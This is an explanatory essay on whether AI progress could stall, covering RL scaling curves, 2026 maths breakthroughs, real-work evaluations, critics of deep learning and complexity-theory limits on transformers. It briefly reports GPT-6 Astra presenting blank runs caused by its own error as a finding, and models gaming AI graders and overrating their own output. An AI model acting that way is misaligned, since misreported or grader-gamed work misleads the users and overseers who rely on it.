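R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after training with an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved before training. A is the asymptote, which the share approaches but never exceeds. M is the compute needed for half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the paper's best recipe, B was about 2. With that value, a run makes 90% of its total gain after using three times M, and 99% after ten times M. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes something else.

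Changing the training recipe can raise the asymptote, A. In one experiment, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when Khatri and colleagues used higher numerical precision in the model's last layer. The software that generated the solutions and the software that trained the model on them had been rounding numbers differently, so they computed slightly different probabilities for each word. Much of the shortfall came from this rounding, but someone who had seen only the first curve might have concluded that the method had reached its limit.

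Longer solutions, larger batches and a larger model also raised the asymptote. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the training compute. Many other popular changes mainly affected how quickly a run reached its asymptote. The improvements overlap, since going back to the old precision in the final recipe made little difference to the smaller model.

The curves are useful for planning a run, but they don't show that reinforcement learning as a whole has a ceiling, because the formula guarantees a plateau, as it did for Shukla's benchmark curve, and each curve describes only one model trained on one fixed set of problems. The longest test was fairly convincing, since a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000, but it covered only one doubling of compute. Cheng and colleagues found that these predictions were more reliable for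 some subjects and training mixtures than for others.

One source of recent growth, the rising share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning, will certainly end. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer starting from there can increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it uses as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Genewein and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute has now begun to match pretraining compute. From here, it therefore can't grow much faster than the whole training budget.

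### Mathematics in 2026

Models have advanced far in mathematics, where answers can be checked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a test of research-level mathematics. The model had also helped solve long-standing open problems, and OpenAI released two more results, on the gaps between prime numbers, when it launched the model. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI said this meant the end of one era and the beginning of another.

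The change was sudden. OpenAI's chief scientist says that solutions to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

Mathematicians can check a proof of an open problem line by line, even though there is no known answer to compare it with. Software can check it too if somebody writes the proof in a formal language. Models can therefore keep advancing in mathematics after they have gone beyond what people have solved. The results also show that models can do more than repeat solutions from their training data, since nobody had written these solutions down.

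The breakthroughs don't settle the argument about base models, because they came with a better pretrained model. To separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have to give the base model the same problems and count how many attempts it needed.

Checking also covers only part of a mathematician's job. Software can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is interesting or likely to be useful elsewhere. People judge those qualities themselves, often years later.

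### Work without an automatic checker

Most jobs depend on judgement much more than proofs do, and experiments on small models don't clearly show whether skills learned with a checker carry over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Sun and colleagues found that their trained models could solve harder puzzles and new combinations of familiar ones, but mostly failed when a puzzle needed a different kind of idea.

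In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in.

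The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person might also set the limit too low, but a good researcher would probably wonder why so many answers were blank.

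In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. An index built from benchmarks can evidently miss large differences in how useful models are at work.

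Everyday errands are difficult for AI agents too. In a test called ShellBench, leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts at tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In 79.5% of cases, they overlooked that somebody had to collect a child from school. Progress has been much faster in a video game, where the program keeps score. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

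Some users are more impressed. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, with uneven abilities. He asked it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter to tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Such work is hard to grade because it would take a year to find out whether the business earned the money.

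### Nine minutes or nine hours

The gap between benchmarks and real work looks even wider in data from inside AI companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's use of AI with estimates based on benchmark scores. In the company data, the models could do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions, unsolvable tasks and broken tools. The benchmark-based estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

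Part of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR's time horizons use the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's figures are based on how long its own experts would take, this could explain a factor of ten and leave a factor of about three. Naam accepts that METR understood this problem and has been working on more realistic tests, and that *AI 2027* had warned that performance on real work could lag well behind benchmarks.

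The six and nine hours are also extrapolations, based on a rule of thumb that a model's time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The longest horizon on METR's own chart at 80% success was four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Most of the difference could come from the speed of experts, although OpenAI's staff were probably using newer and better models by the autumn.

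Another difficulty is that employees choose which tasks to give to AI. As models improve, people may hand over harder or vaguer work, which would hold down the success rate. It is hard to distinguish this from a real lack of progress using OpenAI's data.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the time horizon on real work doubled every seven months, it would reach today's benchmark estimate in about three years, so a constant gap would mean a delay rather than a stall. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't yet show a trend.

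### If only uncheckable work stalled

In such a stall, models would keep proving theorems and winning games, but their grades on open-ended work would stay the same for several generations. This would resemble the "AI as a Narrow Tool" scenario from Hobbs and colleagues.

Results so far are mixed. On Epoch AI's staff tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 65% in October and GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same in November, while Anthropic's Fable models rose from 65% to 82%. The two rounds may not be fully comparable, and a few weeks is too short to establish a stall. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's own test of longer professional assignments. Epoch AI has dropped one basic task, making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 usually does it well enough on the first try.

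The most obvious way to end the stall is to make more work checkable. Experts can break a good legal memo into dozens of requirements, and another model can check each one. This gives the kind of partial credit that got Sun and colleagues' model started. But the model then learns to produce what the grader rewards, which may not be what the user wanted. Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly and bad at working out what the user asked for. Hong found that models rated their own output above better work by people. Training with such a grader could make a model's work worse while raising its score.

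People could do the grading instead. Each of Cheng and colleagues' training runs, which were small by industry standards, produced about 1.6 million solutions. If an expert needed 15 minutes per solution, grading one run would take about 410,000 hours and cost $41 million at $100 an hour. A leading company could afford this for a few important jobs, but not for every profession at the scale of its largest runs.

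Real results, such as profits or patients' health, are harder to fake but arrive slowly and depend partly on luck. A model that practised by starting businesses might get each reward only after a year, and then learn the wrong lesson from a lucky success. Training on real results could work for tasks where they come quickly, such as answering customers' questions, long before it worked for running a company.

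Better pretraining could also help, because it needs no checker. A model that predicts text better might give better legal or business advice without practising either, as earlier models did. If it produced good work more often, graders would have more good examples to reward. The stall would then probably be temporary in jobs where experts eventually agree on what good work is. Where they never agree, as with the best ending for a novel, developers would have no stable target to train towards, and nobody would have an agreed way to tell whether progress had stopped.

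## Abilities that deep learning may lack

Developers can end a shortage of chips, text or graders by getting more of them. But some critics think deep learning can't produce certain abilities, however much of these it gets. If they are right, models would keep improving at other things but stall on any task that needs a missing ability, until somebody changed the method.

Suppose a forecaster in London records the temperature every hour from January to June and fits a flexible curve to the readings. Ten times as many readings from those months would make the curve more accurate for that period. But the curve would still rise after June and predict a very hot December, because nothing in it represents the cycle of the seasons.

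The forecaster could switch to a curve that repeats every year, or also collect readings from July to December. Critics of deep learning generally recommend changing the method, while developers have mostly added more varied data. The critics rely on observed failures rather than proofs, so their case depends on whether the failures persist as models improve.

### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus made the best-known version of this argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), published in the magazine Nautilus. He wrote that deep learning systems are excellent at interpolating between examples they have seen but often perform poorly on anything new. For example, a self-driving Tesla failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road.

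Marcus thinks the missing mechanism is symbol manipulation, which ordinary software uses. The rule x = y + 2 gives the right answer for every value of y, including numbers nobody has tried. A network trained only on examples of the rule may learn an approximation that fails for numbers very different from those in the examples. He recommended hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

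One piece of evidence came from a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, so players can't memorise the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1. Marcus also doubted that larger models would reason better. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who mixed a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drank it and died.

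Models have since become much better at reasoning than the article suggested they would. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is hard to describe as interpolation. If Marcus stretched the word to cover any new combination of known techniques, it would cover most human mathematics too. In 2026, models also learned to win Slay the Spire, which is simpler than NetHack but also changes with every game.

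Marcus was more accurate about where progress would be fastest. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) expected extra reasoning time to help most in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data. He doubted it would work as well in the open-ended real world, and models still lag there. But he also thought AI companies were making only mild improvements, which is no longer a reasonable description.

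### LeCun on models of the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to relying on language models, not to deep learning in general. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to start a company that would build an alternative.

LeCun described that alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He thinks AI needs a world model, which takes the present situation and a possible action and predicts what would happen next. The system could then try out plans in this model before acting, much as a person can tell, without trying it, that pulling a tablecloth will break the plates. LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the physical world to teach this. He wants to train networks on video and have them predict an abstract summary of the next scene instead of every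 pixel.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains this. He predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text, but language models were soon answering such questions correctly. Describing how objects move is still much easier than handling them, though, and his doubts about physical skills remain open while robots can't do ordinary housework.

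LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks, because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

If a model makes an error on 0.1% of tokens and can't correct it, a 100-token answer is correct 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. Current models often write far more than 10,000 tokens and still finish with a correct answer, because reasoning models notice many of their mistakes and go back to fix them. The calculation is still a good description of tasks where models don't notice their mistakes.

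### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-disputed experiment on how models cope with longer problems. They used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and rearranging blocks.

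*The Illusion of Thinking* compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they had room to write more. Telling the models how to solve the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to generalise was fundamentally limited.

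Alex Lawsen replied within days in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. He objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, which is more than the models could write in one answer. A model might therefore know the method and still fail. Lawsen recommended accepting other kinds of answer, which could include a short program that prints the moves.

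However, eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, so the length of the answer doesn't explain why models failed there. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally but without making progress.

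The River Crossing results had a more serious flaw. Apple's tests used a boat that held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had therefore marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, using up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of moves work. Adding pairs makes the solution longer but doesn't necessarily make it harder to find.

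LeCun's formula may explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets 99.7% of moves right and never recovers from a mistake, it will solve the seven-disk puzzle 68% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 46% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle 5% of the time. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model is equally good at every move. The formula doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

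*BeyondBench* (2025), a later set of reasoning tests, includes an example of how a single mistake can ruin an attempt. A small Qwen model made 22 correct moves in the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and then an illegal one. It made more invalid moves and stopped at move 63, reporting that it had finished the puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves.

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues got around the problem in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They asked a small language model for one move at a time, gave it the rule for choosing each move, and selected the move by a vote among repeated answers. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The model didn't have to discover the method, but the models Apple tested had failed even when given it. Apple had found a real weakness in following long procedures, but developers could fix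 it without changing the network.

### Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, who created a widely used deep learning library, argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence. A developer can give a system almost any skill with enough practice data, so Chollet thinks tests should measure how efficiently a system learns something new. His foundation, ARC Prize, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

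The foundation's tests are called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. If deep learning could only reuse patterns from training, even very large models should keep failing these puzzles.

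For years, deep learning systems failed most ARC puzzles. In ARC Prize's 2025 competition, the winning entry solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The 2026 winner solved 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winner's makers say in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) that their system used open-source AI and had no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

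ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all of them, while the best model scored 0.37%. The scoring exaggerates this gap. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that finishes a level with ten times as many actions as that player gets 1% for it.

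In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models noticed what individual actions did but didn't combine these observations into a working model of the game. They also mistook new games for familiar ones. These errors are clear examples of the failures LeCun and Marcus had described.

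Four months later, GPT-6 Astra had all but solved the test:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
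| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The memory features also keep its hidden reasoning between actions and condense older material when the record gets too long.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It says that efficiency still separates people from brute-force approaches, but that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Astra's notes recorded each game's rules, the positions of objects and the next steps of its plan in a compact, algebra-like shorthand. This is close to the world model that earlier models had failed to build.

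ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra AGI. The games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations. The test counts only the actions a model takes during a game, not the enormous amount of earlier training. ARC Prize keeps many of the games private so that models can't memorise them, but developers may have trained their models on similar ones. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from such training.

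Each ARC-AGI test measures one gap in AI's abilities, and models closed the ARC-AGI-3 gap in less than six months. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas, and plans to release it in early 2027. The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, though Chollet's critics could still complain that he picks a new missing ability whenever models acquire the last one.

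### Sutton on learning from experience

Supporters of scaling often quote Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called language models a dead end. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. They also stop learning once developers release them.

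Sutton thinks the missing ability is continual learning, in which a system keeps changing as it acts and sees the results. Developers can't get this simply by leaving the training on, because the weight changes that let a network learn new material can damage what it learned earlier. Sutton and colleagues also reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained by standard methods on a long series of tasks gradually became worse at learning, until they did no better than a shallow network. The researchers prevented this decline by repeatedly resetting a small number of little-used units, so it isn't a permanent limit of neural networks.

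Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. None had done so by December 2026, and the leading models' weights were still usually fixed after release. But reinforcement learning now makes up a large share of their training, so they have moved some way towards learning from experience before release.

Deep learning may also lack sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little experience. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had driven for millions of hours and were still working up to driving on motorways and in snow. But the teenager has already spent sixteen years seeing and moving around, with a brain that evolution shaped for learning, so it may be fairer to compare the driving lessons with what a model learns after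 pretraining.

By that comparison, models have become much more efficient. In August 2025, Second Thoughts doubted that models could learn a truly new idea from a few examples in a prompt, because they couldn't solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which require this ability. Models can now solve these puzzles, which by the same reasoning suggests that they can learn new ideas this way.

Developers can also add memory without changing a model's weights. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning from one action to the next. The official test discarded that reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn the games therefore came from losing its earlier reasoning.

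Notes can only partly replace learning. An employee who forgot everything overnight and read an excellent set of notes each morning would know the rules and the state of every project, but would have trouble building up skills that nobody can fully write down. Developers can train some of these skills into the next model, and new models can come out quickly, as when OpenAI released three versions of GPT-6 between September and mid-November 2026. But training a new model wouldn't help with knowledge that a customer wants to keep private.

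If continual learning is the missing ability, models should keep getting better at tasks they can finish in one session but level off in jobs where people improve over months. An employer could test this by giving a model and a new employee the same job and comparing how much each improves between the first week and six months later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to share part of Sutton's view. According to Second Thoughts, he said at the launch of GPT-5 that AI would be AGI once it could learn continuously.

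### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, takes a position between these critics and the people who expect scaling to be enough. In a November 2025 interview, also with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on getting better models from more compute and data. He thought the field was now returning to research, but with much bigger computers. He believed a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI could do.

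Sutskever thinks the main problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career. He likened models to the first student because developers train them heavily on the kinds of problems that appear in tests. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then level off, and thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

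Evidence from the first year after the interview partly supports him. Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms, as he would expect. Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ greatly in how well they do real work, which fits his comparison. But OpenAI improved its models in 2026 partly by scaling up pretraining, so the age of scaling hadn't ended. His forecast for human-like learning runs from 2030 to 2045, so it can't be judged yet.

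### When a fix becomes a new paradigm

Defenders of deep learning reply that models keep gaining abilities they were said to lack. Models now answer questions about everyday physics, work out the rules of unfamiliar games and prove new theorems. Some of these abilities came with larger models and others with reinforcement learning or better memory. Genewein and colleagues note that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

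This record makes it risky to call any particular failure permanent, but it is weaker evidence that no ability is missing. Researchers can solve the easier problems first, so a long run of successes doesn't guarantee the next one. They also put the most effort into tests with clear scores, and there is no well-established test of whether a model gets better at a job over six months.

People can also disagree about what counts as a modest change. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs" (large language models), but still thought that AGI needed new ideas. Someone else could describe the same systems as ordinary language models with more reinforcement learning. Deep learning can never reach a dead end if any successful addition to it counts as deep learning, but it has already reached several if every important addition counts as a new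 paradigm.

Some new approaches would still count as deep learning if the paradigm is defined as large neural networks trained by gradient descent on large amounts of data. LeCun's world models would fit this definition, since he wants to train large networks on video. If he succeeded, it would show that language models had been a dead end, but not that deep learning had been. A continual learner might fit too, if it used gradient descent to learn from a stream of experience. Adding memory features clearly wouldn't create a new paradigm, because the trained network stays the same.

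Symbolic systems are harder to classify. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53%, higher than either system alone. The program is plainly outside deep learning, but the combination is partly inside it.

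Marcus told Communications of the ACM that even combining language models with classical AI wouldn't be enough to build a system that observes something and forms a structured account of how it works. GPT-6 Astra seems to have done this in shorthand for dozens of small games, and it had no code interpreter in the main tests. As with code interpreters, Marcus could credit the symbols, while his opponents could credit the network that learned to use them. But nobody built the shorthand's symbols into Astra, which counts against the claim that networks need a separate symbolic component for such tasks.

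For tests of this kind, Chollet accepts general-purpose features that are available to all of a developer's customers, but not software designed for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6's results show why this distinction matters. According to The Decoder, with hand-built software it scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game that the software's designers knew, and 0% on one they didn't. The designers had supplied the ability that the model lacked on the game they knew.

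How long a stall lasted would depend more on what developers had to replace than on whether the fix was given a new name. They could add a better memory to existing models within months. A new training method might require another large pretraining run but could use the same chips and text. LeCun's approach might need large amounts of video and robot data, which take longer to collect. If the missing ability required an entirely different kind of computer, developers would also have to replace most of their hardware, and the stall could continue for many years after somebody found the right idea.

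## Proofs that a ceiling exists

A mathematically proven limit can never go away, unlike a shortage or a missing idea. It applies to every system of the kind the proof covers, including ones not yet built, so a proof is the strongest reason to call a stall permanent.

Anthropic's Claude proved a limit like this in November 2026. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that for a 13-by-13 grid it is a sum of more than six billion products. The determinant, which differs only in having some minus signs (ad − bc), has fast shortcuts. Claude proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of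 the grid's size.

This ceiling will never go away, but it is no reason to expect AI research to stall, since people can't calculate the permanents of large matrices either and hardly ever need to. A theorem is evidence of a dead end for deep learning only if it meets three conditions. Its assumptions must be true of the systems that developers build. It must cover typical cases, because a system that fails only on rare or specially constructed ones can still be very useful. And it must not rule out human intelligence as well, since people are intelligent despite it.

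A problem's worst case can be much harder than its typical case. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fast method finds the shortest tour through many cities in every case. But Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no other tour could be even 0.01% shorter. A delivery driver could have used the tour without waiting for proof that it was the shortest possible, which took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years' work by one computer.

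The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP.

### Answering in one pass

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, which is why developers can train transformers efficiently on thousands of chips. But a transformer that answers immediately uses the same number of layers for a long problem as for a short one.

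Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups. A person can follow the ball through any number of swaps by taking them one at a time. A transformer could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds are enough for a million swaps, but doubling the number of swaps adds another round, so any fixed number of layers will be too few for a long enough sequence.

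Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this kind of intuition into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. They proved that circuits of a fixed depth can do anything a one-pass transformer can, if the circuits may grow wider as the input gets longer. Complexity theorists call the problems such circuits can solve TC⁰. Following the ball is probably outside TC⁰, and so is working out whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together.

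The theorem's main assumption is that the precision of the model's internal numbers can increase only slowly with the length of the input. This is reasonable, because real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, the problem affects the whole paradigm, because training at massive scale depends on parallel computing.

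However, the theorem still allows a model to solve any problem that is short enough, and that limit might be very high. In the cups example, if each round took one layer, a model with 100 layers could in principle follow more swaps than anyone could ever list.

The limits also depend on unproved conjectures. Fortnow's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025) roughly models trained networks using a version of TC⁰ that allows a separately designed circuit for each input length. Nobody has proved that these circuits can't solve every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Fortnow would be astonished if they could, but he thinks AI has shown them to be far more powerful than he expected.

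Conjectures about hardness are sometimes wrong. Eurasia Review reports that in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, that are fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis set a minimum on how quickly the time to solve such problems must grow with the size of the problem. The algorithms don't settle whether P equals NP or show that one-pass transformers can follow the ball.

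The theorem's most important restriction is that it covers only models that answer immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it no longer applies if the model can read its own earlier output, as it does when it writes out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought"). In the cup game, such a model can write down where the ball is after each swap and use that to work out the next position.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) calculates how much this adds. Most of the table below comes from that paper, and the last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

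| Steps written for an input of n tokens | If n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | At most slightly more |
| About n | 1,000 | Problems like following the ball |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Any fixed power of n | – | Every problem in P |
| Unlimited | – | Anything a computer can compute |

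The positive results assume a slightly modified transformer, and they show only that suitable weights exist. Training might not find them.

Writing out steps removes the ceiling but takes time. A model can read thousands of input tokens at once but has to write its output one token after another, so extra chips don't speed up a single chain of thought much. For an input of n = 10,000 tokens, n² steps would mean writing 100 million tokens, which would take about 12 days at 100 tokens a second. Merrill and Sabharwal expect such long chains to be impractical for large models. But a model with a code interpreter could write a short program that does the same work in about a second.

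The theorem therefore doesn't apply to how leading developers now use their models on hard problems. The limit isn't unique to models either, since a person who had to name the right cup after one glance at a long list of swaps would also fail.

### Learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much broader claim. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, but say they have proved that nobody can build a human-like system by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

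They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The right side is the probability of doing so by chance, plus a small margin ε(n) that may shrink as the situations become more complex, though not too fast. If people might do 10 of 1,000 possible things, a random choice would succeed 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than that. Dr Ingenia's method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

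The proof connects this task to another, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in that task is a string of bits followed by one more bit. Either some short, fast program predicts the final bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved it intractable, in the sense that a fast solution would give fast solutions to every problem in NP.

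If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, somebody could give it the bit strings as "situations" and the final bits as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, the bits would have a pattern, and otherwise they wouldn't. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. No fast solution exists, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia's method can't exist either. They describe any human-like AI built in the next few decades as a "decoy" that will prove very unlike a person when researchers test it rigorously.

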